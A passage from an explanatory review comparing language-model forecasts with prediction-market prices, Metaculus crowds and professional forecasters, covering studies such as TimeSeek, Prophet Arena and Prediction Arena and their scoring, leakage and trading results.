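Halawi and colleagues reported a similar gain almost two years before Bridgewater. Their system searched for news, summarized the articles and averaged six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4, one of which they had trained on forecasts that beat the crowd. On 914 questions from five sites, the system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149. A blend that gave the crowd 80% of the weight, a share chosen using earlier questions, scored 0.146. The crowd forecast was a market price on only two of the sites, Polymarket and Manifold. The system also relied on date-limited news searches, so leaks of later information may explain some of the improvement.

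Both the news and the special training seem to have contributed to the gain. When Halawi and colleagues removed both, the system scored 0.206 and the blend scored 0.150, no better than the crowd. With news but no special training, the blend scored 0.148, about 0.001 better than the crowd. The blend was most useful when the crowd was unsure. For crowd forecasts between 30% and 70%, a simple average of crowd and system scored 0.233, compared with 0.240 for the crowd.

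Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, looked for an edge in markets that should suit a language model. Kalshi's "mention markets" pay out if a company says a particular word on its next earnings call, where executives discuss results with investors. The researchers tested forecasts made a week before each call, on 856 contracts across 70 calls. GPT-5.1 scored 0.264 with no background material, 0.237 with news, 0.204 with the transcript of the company's previous call, and 0.199 with both.

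The market price scored 0.140, much better than the model (lower is better). Adding the price to the prompt as one more fact improved the model's score to 0.167. Telling the model to start from the price and adjust it only in light of the evidence improved the score to 0.147, still worse than the price alone. A blend of the model's forecast and the price, with 70% of the weight on the price, scored 0.1392, compared with 0.1402 for the price alone.

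A gain of 0.001 is weak evidence, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. The contracts are also not independent, because they come in groups of about 12 per call. One passage in the paper gives the price's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain larger, but the tables all give 0.1402. One of the researchers works at Kalshi. As in the earlier work, the model was most useful when the market was undecided. In the 30 cases where the price was between 50% and 60% and the model favored the other side, the model was closer to the outcome 17 times. Where the price was above 70%, the model was closer in 1 case out of 14.

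Tao and colleagues found no gain with models from 2026. They collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, and 144 had settled by the time of scoring. On each question's last day of evidence, the market scored 0.176 and the average of four models scored 0.219, where lower is better. A blend with half the weight on the models scored 0.189, and one with a fifth of the weight on them scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market price. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model they tested separately, scored 0.208 on its own.

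The identity from the Bridgewater test shows why the results differ:

| Study | Price or crowd | Model | Blend | Weight on model | Gap between model and price | Implied D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 20% | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| *AIA Forecaster* | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 33% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 30% | 0.007 | 0.014 |
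| Tao and colleagues | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 | 20% | 0.043 | 0.035 |

In the first three studies, D is larger than the gap, so giving the model some weight improves the price. No positive weight would have helped in the last study, where D is smaller than the gap. The models in that study disagreed with the market nearly as much as Bridgewater's system did, but were wrong more often when they disagreed.

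This does not mean that newer models add less than older ones. Tao and colleagues mostly used cheaper models, which read saved search results and could not follow up on them, and they did not combine ten runs or add a supervisor. They also left out questions priced below 10% or above 90%, and about 70% of their questions were on sports and culture. On standard sports bets, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of the models' deficit came from other subjects and from cultural questions such as album sales.

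Tao and colleagues had a model examine the cases in which the forecasters were much less accurate than the market price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the accuracy gap to public information the forecasters did not receive as to information they misread. For one album, every search service returned sales projections of 46,000 copies or less. The market price implied a 99% chance of sales above 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Traders seem to have been watching sales data that did not appear in ordinary search results.

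A system with better documents can forecast much better in a narrow field. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether announced corporate takeovers will go through. It avoids the open web because of leakage and uses merger agreements, regulatory filings, shareholder records and other dated sources. It was also trained on explanations of past deals, written with knowledge of how those deals ended. On 404 large deals, it scored 0.151, where lower is better, against 0.199 for probabilities inferred from share prices. General-purpose models that read the same material scored between 0.201 and 0.259, so the documents were not enough without the training.

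These scores are not comparable with the others because they give half the weight to deals that ended badly for shareholders, which were only about 14% of the test. The share price is also a less direct benchmark than the price of a prediction market contract. To turn it into a probability, Jajal and colleagues had to estimate what the shares would be worth if the deal collapsed. Some of the system's advantage may come from errors in that estimate, which a trader cannot profit from.

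## Prophet Arena and TimeSeek: when models come closest to the price

A contract that opened yesterday at 50 cents gives a model more room to improve on the price than one that closes tomorrow at 98 cents. Halawi et al. and Kim et al. both found their models most useful when the market was undecided. Prophet Arena and TimeSeek, two tests built on Kalshi markets, evaluate models at different points in a market's life and show more precisely when they beat the price.

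### Prophet Arena's live forecasts

Each day, Prophet Arena adds 20 Kalshi events whose outcomes are still unknown. An event such as "Who will win the NBA championship?" contains a separate yes-or-no contract for each team. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a single search model collects recent news about each event, and every forecasting model gets the same articles and the same snapshot of Kalshi's prices. The forecasting models do no searching of their own, so differences in their scores reflect how they use information. Each new forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the close. If the first is 16 days before the close, the next are 8, 4 and 2 days before it.

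About three quarters of the 1,367 events that had settled by October 11, 2025 were in sports. Yang and colleagues simulated returns by putting one dollar into each contract, on whichever side was the better value given the model's forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Returned per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.91 |
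| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 |

GPT-5's lead over the price could easily be luck, since each of the two scores is uncertain by about 0.006. Its lead was larger on samples with less sport. On 152 events divided equally among sports, entertainment, politics and everything else, it scored 0.128 and the price scored 0.149. But the models were given the price, as on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard. In a separate test on 100 events, models given only prices did almost as well on average as those given prices and news, so most of the accuracy in the table probably comes from the price.

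None of the 23 model configurations broke even. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, returning 98 cents per dollar. The market's own forecasts returned 90 cents. A forecaster who agrees with the price has no reason to bet, but the betting rule buys Yes when the forecast equals the price, so the 90 cents appears to be roughly what a trader would get back from buying Yes on everything.

### Scoring worse than the price and still making money

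Yang and colleagues give an example in which the less accurate forecaster makes more money. An event has a true chance of 60%, and Yes costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.33, much worse than the price's 0.25. But the forecast and the true chance are both above the price, so the forecaster buys Yes and earns 10 cents per contract on average. A forecaster who says 45% has a better expected score, 0.2625, but buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average.

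Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how the two quantities are related. Suppose a trader buys more contracts the more the forecast differs from the price, specifically 2 × (forecast − price) of them, with a negative number meaning No. Ignoring costs,

expected profit = (price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score) + (forecast − price)²

In the example, the trader buys 0.8 contracts. The first term is 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08 and the second is 0.4² = 0.16, so the expected profit is 8 cents. The average of the second term over many markets is D in the earlier blending identity. Before costs, a trader who sizes bets this way makes money if D is larger than the model's deficit in Brier score. Under the same condition, giving the model a small weight improves the price, so the model adds information.

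The same group applied this strategy to more than 94,000 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket. Its July 2026 results are much more favorable to the models than those of 2025:

| Model | Brier advantage over the price (95% interval) | Simulated return | Part due to accuracy | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0076 (0.0014 to 0.0136) | 38.9% | 11.7 | 27.2 |
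| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 (0.0008 to 0.0073) | 29.0% | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 (0.0003 to 0.0067) | 26.7% | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.5, best prompt | −0.0059 (−0.0129 to 0.0009) | 16.8% | −15.4 | 32.2 |

The first three models were more accurate than the price, but the lower ends of their intervals are close to zero, and with 18 models in the test, one of the three could have beaten the price by luck. GPT-5.5 is a real case of the pattern in the example, because it scored somewhat worse than the price but had a positive return. Most of the 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, lost money. The returns use recorded bid and ask prices but assume that no trade moves the market. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

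### Why models fall behind near the close

In the 2025 data, several leading models beat the price when they forecast well ahead of the close. The price then improved faster than the models did, and in the last few hours it was clearly more accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that models incorporate news more slowly than markets do. Some Kalshi markets stay open during a match, so traders can watch the game while a model has only articles written before the match began. Yang and colleagues therefore left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results.

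Slow news can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also given the latest price. A model that repeated that price would have matched the market at every stage, so the models must have made their forecasts worse by moving away from an accurate price. They mostly seem to have moved toward 50%. For contracts that paid out, most models gave probabilities below the market price, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave one near 100% even when the price was almost that high. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Looking only at contracts that paid out exaggerates how much moving toward 50% hurt accuracy, because it leaves out the favorites that lost.

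### TimeSeek: five points in a market's life

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) hid the market price from its models, so they could not copy it. It tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets, 30 each from politics, sports, economics, science and technology, and finance. Each model forecast each market at five points, from just after it opened to just before it closed, with and without web search.

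Lee and colleagues report a skill score, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the price's. A skill score of 0.10 means that the model's Brier score was 10% lower than the price's, and −1 means that it was twice as high. These are the results with search for five of the ten models:

| Share of the market's life elapsed | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
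| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 | −0.62 |

Four of the ten models beat the price just after the market opened. Only Claude did so a quarter of the way through, and none did later. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small leads may be luck, but every model did much worse against the price as time went on.

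Part of the decline comes from the skill score itself, which divides the gap between the model's and the price's Brier scores by the price's score. A model whose Brier score is 0.02 worse than the price's has a skill score of −0.1 if the price scores 0.20, and −1 if the price scores 0.02. Prices are usually much more accurate near the close, so the same gap lowers the skill score far more there.

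A more serious problem with the early successes is that the models may have had information that traders lacked at the time. Lee and colleagues used only markets that settled after October 2025, the latest cutoff among their models, to keep outcomes out of the training data. But half of the markets ran for 89 days or more, so many must have opened before that date. A model asked to forecast as of August could have learned about September's events in training. This would help the models most at the opening, and it might explain why GPT-5.2 beat the price then without search, with a skill score of 0.125, when Douven's models did so badly from memory. The searches also relied on a date filter, and both El Lahib and colleagues and Tao and colleagues found that such filters can leak outcomes.

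Prophet Arena avoids both problems because its models forecast events that have not happened yet. It shows a similar crossover, but its models were given the market price, so its results can't confirm that a model forecasting without the price would beat an early price.

Search improved every model's overall result, most of all just before the close, though it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on economics and sports but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the price on politics without search (−0.005) and did much worse than the price with search (−0.484). Claude beat the price on sports (by 0.294) and economics (by 0.163), but every model did worse than the price on politics and finance. Each subject had only 30 markets, so a few surprising outcomes could change these figures a lot.

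### Why models do better when the price is near 50%

The level of the price mattered even more than the date. The last column of this table shows how a hypothetical forecaster would do if they knew only the price and always moved it halfway toward 50%. It assumes the prices are right and uses a typical price from each group (55%, 65%, 80% and 95%).

| Price | Forecasts per model | Models that beat the price | Claude Opus 4.5 | Worst model | Hedger who knows only the price |
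|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 129 | 7 of 10 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.00 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 100 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 267 | 0 of 10 | −0.19 | −0.86 | −0.14 |
| Below 10%, or above 90% | 254 | 0 of 10 | −0.69 | −1.68 | −1.07 |

The hedger's Brier score is almost the same as the price's when the price is near 50%, but more than twice as high when the price is 95%. Hedging could therefore explain much of why the models did poorly where the market was nearly certain. The models never saw the price, so they can't have hedged exactly this way, but any forecaster who stays away from 0% and 100% has the same problem. Ordinary mistakes also worsen a model's score relative to the price most when the market is nearly certain, because a confident price that is right leaves almost no room for improvement.

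ForecastBench has a weaker version of the same pattern. Dominus sorted its market forecasts by how far the price was from 50%. Relative to the market, the average forecaster did best in the group closest to 50%, where its Brier score was 0.035 better than in the group farthest away. This is a difference rather than a ratio, so it avoids the skill score's problem with small denominators. Among the 90 forecasters not clearly worse than the market, the difference was only 0.013, so much of the pattern comes from weak forecasters who lose badly when the price is close to 0% or 100%. Good forecasters avoid most of those losses, perhaps by staying near the price.

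Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the markets they studied. Gemini 3 made 94% of its forecasts within 15 points of the price, and a Claude Opus model made 89%. Both were about as accurate as the market. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 made 67% and 59% of their forecasts within that range, and both were much less accurate than the market.

When the price is near 50%, a forecaster who only hedges can at best match it, so hedging does not explain how a model could beat it. Claude was not hedging in TimeSeek. In 68 of its 129 forecasts on these markets, it was more than 20 points away from the price, and it was right in 81% of those cases. Many of the 68 are repeated forecasts on the same markets at different dates. But even if they amounted to only 25 independent bets, a result that far above 50% would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

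The advantage is almost too large to come from insight alone. A price near 50% has a Brier score of about 0.25, so a skill score of 0.30 means that Claude scored about 0.175. By the same reasoning as for Cassi's lead on ForecastBench, a real advantage of 0.075 requires prices that are typically wrong by at least 27 percentage points. A busy market is unlikely to leave an error that large if anyone with a search engine could find it. Such an error is more plausible in a market that has just opened. If the only offers are a bid of 10 cents and an ask of 90, the midpoint is 50%, but nobody holds that opinion and nobody can trade at that price. Leaked outcomes and news from after the forecast date would also help most near 50%, because knowing the answer improves the score most there.

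TimeSeek cannot separate these explanations, because newness, uncertainty and thin trading probably go together, and Lee and colleagues don't report whether the markets priced near 50% were mostly new. The 2026 models in Gu and colleagues' work slightly beat prices over a much larger set of markets, so real insight likely accounts for some of the advantage in TimeSeek. But those models' advantages were 0.003 to 0.008, at most about a tenth of what Claude seemed to have on TimeSeek's undecided markets.

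### Disagreements that hurt the score but might pay

When the price was below 10% or above 90%, Claude disagreed by more than 20 points 81 times and won 20% of the time. Its skill score in these cases was −0.72, which supports Lee and colleagues' view that forecasters who want accuracy should defer to the market. But betting on the unlikely side of such a contract costs less than 10 cents before the spread and fees. "Winning" seems to mean that the unlikely outcome happened. If so, these bets would have paid out about twice as often as their prices implied, and Claude was right that the long shots were underpriced but badly overestimated their chances. Lee and colleagues did not simulate trading, and sixteen wins from an unknown number of separate markets are too few to rely on.

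The models' errors overlapped only partly with the market's. For each model, Lee and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of its errors and the size of the market's, and found values from 0.19 to 0.41. These values can't be used in the earlier blending formula, which requires the correlation between errors relative to the true chance. A low correlation isn't necessarily good, because random errors also differ from the market's. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation and was one of the least accurate models.

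The published figures allow a rough test of whether Claude added information. Claude was more than 20 percentage points from the price in 303 of its 750 forecasts. Even if it matched the price on all the others, D must be more than 303/750 × 0.2², or 0.016. Claude's Brier score was 6.8% higher than the price's, so its deficit could have reached 0.016 only if the price had scored about 0.24, almost as bad as always answering 50%. That is very unlikely, because about 70% of the prices were below 30% or above 70%. A blend with a small weight on Claude would therefore almost certainly have beaten the price on these markets, although later knowledge and leaks may account for some of that gain. Averaging models with each other was less useful, and even the best pair, Claude and Kimi K2.5, had a skill score of −0.041.

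### Does thin trading make prices easier to beat?

If weak prices explain the early successes, models should do better in markets with little trading. TimeSeek's markets were mostly small, with a median lifetime trading volume of $35,000, but Lee and colleagues did not break down the results by volume.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested six models on 53 Polymarket markets in the summer of 2025. The models, which ranged from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek R1, received daily news summaries but had no search tools. In the third of markets with the least trading, the median gap between the models' Brier scores and the market price's was only 0.003 to 0.005. In the other two thirds, it was typically above 0.07. The price was still significantly more accurate in every group.

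Thin markets may show a small gap simply because many of their outcomes were nearly certain, not because their prices are easier to match. If a contract costs 1 cent, a model says 7%, and the event doesn't happen, the gap in Brier score is also about 0.005. A group made up mostly of such contracts would therefore show a tiny median gap however good its prices were, and these contracts attract little trading because traders have little to disagree about. Halldórsson did not compare markets with similar prices and different volumes, which would separate the two explanations. Each third also contained only about 18 markets, and the grouping used each market's final volume, which nobody knew when the forecasts were made.

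The thesis also tested whether combining the models' forecasts with the price could improve on the price alone. A regression that weighted each model's forecast and the price did about as well as the market on the data used to fit it, but worse on markets it had not seen. With seven closely related forecasts and 53 outcomes, the regression had far too little data to learn reliable weights, so this result is weak evidence against combining forecasts with the price.

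## Metaculus: bots against the crowd and professional forecasters

A model that beats the price in a thin market may only have beaten a few careless traders. Metaculus has no trading, but its bot tournaments provide a more consistent opponent, a team of ten professional forecasters whom the site selects for their past accuracy. This team was well ahead of the best bots in 2024 and 2025, but its lead has almost disappeared in 2026.

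### How the bot tournaments work

Anyone can build and enter a bot. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions between January and April 2026. Just over half were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Another 31% had numerical answers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and 13% were multiple choice.

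Metaculus released a question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer it. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. The bots answered at the end of those three days, so they may have had slightly fresher news. The professionals could read and discuss each other's forecasts, but neither side could see the other's. This rules out the copying that helped some models on ForecastBench, although both sides could look up a Polymarket or Kalshi price if one existed for the same event.

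On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the contest. The possibility of that kind of luck weakened the case for Cassi's lead over the market price.

The head-to-head score for an event that happens is

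100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

and for an event that doesn't happen, the formula uses the two probabilities of "no" instead. Suppose the bot team says 70% and the professionals say 80%. If the event happens, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −13.4. If it doesn't, the bot team scores 100 × ln(0.30 / 0.20), or +40.5. When the true chance is 80%, the bot team loses 2.6 points on average, and when it is 70%, the bot team gains 2.8.

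This score is closely related to betting profits. If the professionals' probabilities were contract prices, trading cost nothing, and a bot team staked the full Kelly amount on each question, the team's average score would be 100 times the average log growth of its bankroll per question. An average score of −20 would mean that the bankroll shrank by about 18% per question.

### The results since 2024

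| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Bots showed no sign of catching up in the first four seasons. The intervals are so wide that the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck, but the further change in summer is not significant (p = 0.784).

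Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead in summer, which implies the interval in the last row. An average loss of about 6.5 points is just inside that interval. A bot team would lose that much by giving a 42% chance to an event that the professionals correctly gave 60%.

The spring results also suggest that the professionals may still have been slightly better. They outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, a split that would happen only about 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots scored −2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions, which most resemble prediction market contracts, and +3.5 on numeric questions, but Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

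Individual rankings favor the professionals more clearly. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four of the ten did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. These rankings are noisier than the team results, since most individual averages in spring were uncertain by at least six points either way.

Adding bots to a team helped only while the team was small. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Combining a few good forecasters cancels some of their separate mistakes, but the median of a large field depends mainly on its many mediocre members.

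### What a scaffold adds

Metaculus enters its own bots with minimal scaffolds to show what the models can do without much help. Each bot searches for news and gets a prompt of about 30 lines, with instructions to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a way each answer could come about. The bot makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them.

In the first four tournaments, the best plain bot finished fourth, sixth, first and second. It then fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* suggests this is because scaffolds make much more difference once everyone uses a frontier model.

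Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research up to May, estimates how much a good scaffold adds. In autumn 2025, the five best bots running GPT-5 with a scaffold beat the plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress, with a range of roughly six to twelve. This estimate is probably too high for a typical scaffold, because the top five bots in a large field owe part of their lead to luck. Alexander, writing in November, puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialized systems.

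The spring rankings are a less reliable guide because the bots also ran on different models. Developers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, but the best plain bot ran on GPT-5.1.

Letting a model reason for longer also helps. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 gained almost seven points, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only two to three.

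The winning scaffolds mostly do more research than the others. In the autumn 2025 survey, prize winners averaged about 28 language model calls per question, compared with seven for the other developers. The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how a bot from the forecasting company Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer, but the examples show where a bot might have an edge over a market price, because few traders would read such documents for a small profit.

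### Bots against the community prediction

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The community prediction is much more accurate than a typical user and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

Early claims that language models had matched crowds like this one were based on weak tests. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that the combined forecasts of several models rivaled those of a human crowd, but they used only about 30 questions, as Lu (2025) points out in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*. The result was still notable for its time, because many of the individual models from 2023 did no better than answering 50% to every question.

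Another early claim, by Phan and colleagues, came from a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Their system had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after they applied a statistical correction for its calibration, and they did not apply the same correction to the crowd. The result also did not hold up on a different set of questions.

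Lu tested 12 models on questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135 on the main set (lower is better). Crowds scored 0.149 in a study by Halawi and colleagues and 0.121 in one by Karger and colleagues, but each study used different questions, so these scores don't show whether o3 is more accurate than the crowd. The models were significantly less accurate than Metaculus's expert forecasters in Lu's comparison, which is more useful because both groups forecast the same events.

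Metaculus now compares models directly with the community prediction by running plain bots on most of its open questions. In May 2026, the best of these bots were close to the community prediction and about 16 points behind the professional forecasters. If a good scaffold adds even five points, the best scaffolded bots had probably overtaken the community prediction by then.

The bot tournament scores can't confirm this. They compare each bot with everyone else who answered the question, so the average participant scores zero. The top ten bots in spring averaged between 13.2 and 18.9, but they earned those points against other bots, many of them weak. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with the community prediction's average of 14.8 on the main site.

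### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions and the site's most popular tournament for human forecasters. Plain bots have done respectably. Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th in summer 2025 and 23rd in autumn, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in spring 2026. But many of those people answered only a few questions, and among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, 33rd place is slightly below the middle.

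Bots with better scaffolds have finished much higher. According to Alexander, Preseen's bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans. On August 20, shortly before the summer Cup ended, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Metaculus (2026) has scheduled the autumn Cup to run until January 1, 2027, so it has no final result yet.

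Alexander cites a September 16, 2026 article in The Economist as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans in the Cup. The standings fit "equal" better than "beat." Luck has a large influence on results over fifty questions. Lu mentions a simulation in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments of that length. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is also probably lucky as well as good. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match and does not think it proves that bots equal human forecasters.

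It is also unclear whether the bots in the Cup could see the community prediction. On its main site, Metaculus hides this prediction at first and reveals it while the question is still open. Metaculus often scores forecasts at the moment of the reveal, which makes copying impossible. If scoring continues after that, any entrant who can see the community prediction can adjust their forecast toward it. That would help a weak bot avoid large mistakes, but it would not be enough to win, because the winner has to do better than the crowd.

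### What a price includes that a crowd forecast leaves out

The community prediction is a median of individual forecasts, while a market price also depends on how much money traders are willing to risk. Suppose 99 forecasters give Tesla a 40% chance of reaching a delivery target, and one who has bought car registration data gives it 90%. The median stays at 40%. In a market, that forecaster could keep buying "yes" shares until the price approached 90 cents or their money ran out.

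A market also pays people to look for such data. On Metaculus, finding them earns a forecaster a better ranking and perhaps a share of a small prize, which is $5,000 for the whole autumn Cup. In the album market that Tao and colleagues studied, search services missed what traders apparently knew. Bots and professionals could have been equally accurate there and still done much worse than the market price.

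Over time, markets also shift influence toward skilled traders, because the others lose money. The team of 274 bots instead counted each bot equally, however poor its record, and finished 12 points behind the professionals.

Finally, the community prediction can be out of date. A forecast of 40% that a user made last week and hasn't updated still counts, although Metaculus gives older forecasts less weight. Traders on an exchange have more reason to keep their offers current, because an old offer can lose them money to the first person who reads the news. A bot may therefore beat the community prediction just by reading the latest news, but that would rarely be enough to beat the price of a busy contract.

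The same difficulty applies to Market Pulse, Metaculus's contest on financial questions. Metaculus (2026) lists $7,500 in prizes and allows bots to win them, unlike in the Cup. Entrants have to keep updating their forecasts while a question is open, so the contest is closer to trading than a bot tournament is, where one forecast is enough. But the prizes go to those who forecast better than other entrants, so a bot could win by following share prices and other market data more closely than its rivals, without disagreeing with any price.

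A market price is not always harder to beat than a crowd or professional forecast. In a market with few traders, a careful crowd may well be more accurate than the price, and the superforecasters on ForecastBench scored slightly better than the market price. The best bots might also beat some prices if they are about as good as Metaculus's professionals and those professionals are about as good as the superforecasters, but each step of this argument is weak. The superforecasters and the professionals are different people who answered different questions, and the superforecasters' lead over the price is uncertain.

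Metaculus could test the bots directly against prices by recording the Kalshi or Polymarket price when a tournament question closes, wherever a matching contract exists. But a forecaster who knows that a 41-cent contract has a 46% chance of paying out would outscore the price by only about 0.5 points per question. If scores against the price varied as much as the spring scores against the professionals did, detecting that advantage would take about 5,000 questions, or 17 seasons of 297 questions each.

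## Models trading on Kalshi and Polymarket

Trading compares a model directly with the market, and the model pays for every purchase. No model broke even in Prophet Arena's 2025 simulation, but no orders were actually placed. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models real money to trade on their own for eight weeks, and all six lost money on Kalshi.

### Six accounts of $10,000

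Each of the six models started with $10,000 on Kalshi on January 12, 2026, and traded until March 9. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a program showed the model current prices, its open positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses. The model could search the web, write notes for later and place orders. All six had the same prompt, search tool and 29 series of markets, which ranged from stock indexes and temperatures to the Oscars. The program blocked any purchase that would put more than 15% of the account into one market.

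| Model | Trades | Settled positions that won | Return | Loss per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | $4.43 |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | $4.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | $4.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | $2.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | $4.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | $23.84 |

The last column divides each model's total loss by its number of trades. The returns do not include the cost of running the models.

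Many people lose money on these exchanges too. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 midterm elections, according to an analysis CBS News reported in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

From February 9, the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. They lost 1.1% on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result of the six because it made no trades. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which imply a loss of about 11% on Kalshi from February 15 onward. The models would have had to lose another 13% or so in the six days before. The smaller losses on Polymarket may also reflect smaller stakes. Grok 4.20 made 18 trades there, so much of its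 account was probably in cash.

### What separated the better traders from the worse

Weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi. Crosier found that Kalshi's temperature prices are more accurate than the best public forecast in most cities, which makes weather a poor choice of market. A model that looks up the forecast and bets on it wherever the price differs will usually be betting against better information. The models' win rates on weather ranged from 16% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 53% for Grok 4.20.

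GLM-4.7, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all lost between $4.43 and $4.72 per trade, so the ones that traded more lost more. Traders with no edge and similar costs per trade would be expected to show this pattern, although four accounts could match this closely by chance. Similarly, in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays recorded order books, the language model agent lost more than an agent that traded at random, mainly because the random agent traded less.

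Selling before settlement adds to the costs because the trader pays for a second trade. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and for most models these exits lost money on average. On Kalshi, a trader who buys 100 Yes contracts at 41 cents pays $42.70, including the fee. If they sell a minute later, when the bid is still 39 cents, they lose $2 on the difference between the two prices and $3.37 in fees on the two trades. The total loss is $5.37, about an eighth of the original outlay.

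The prompt may have encouraged this. It described two ways to profit: betting on outcomes and "market-making," its term for trading on price movements and closing positions before settlement. But the models could only accept other people's offers, so they paid the spread that real market makers try to earn.

Bet size had a large effect on individual accounts. Grok 4.20 lost $927.64 on a single non-weather position, nearly half of its total loss. GLM-4.7's biggest loss was $367.80, about twenty times its biggest win at settlement, which was $18.24.

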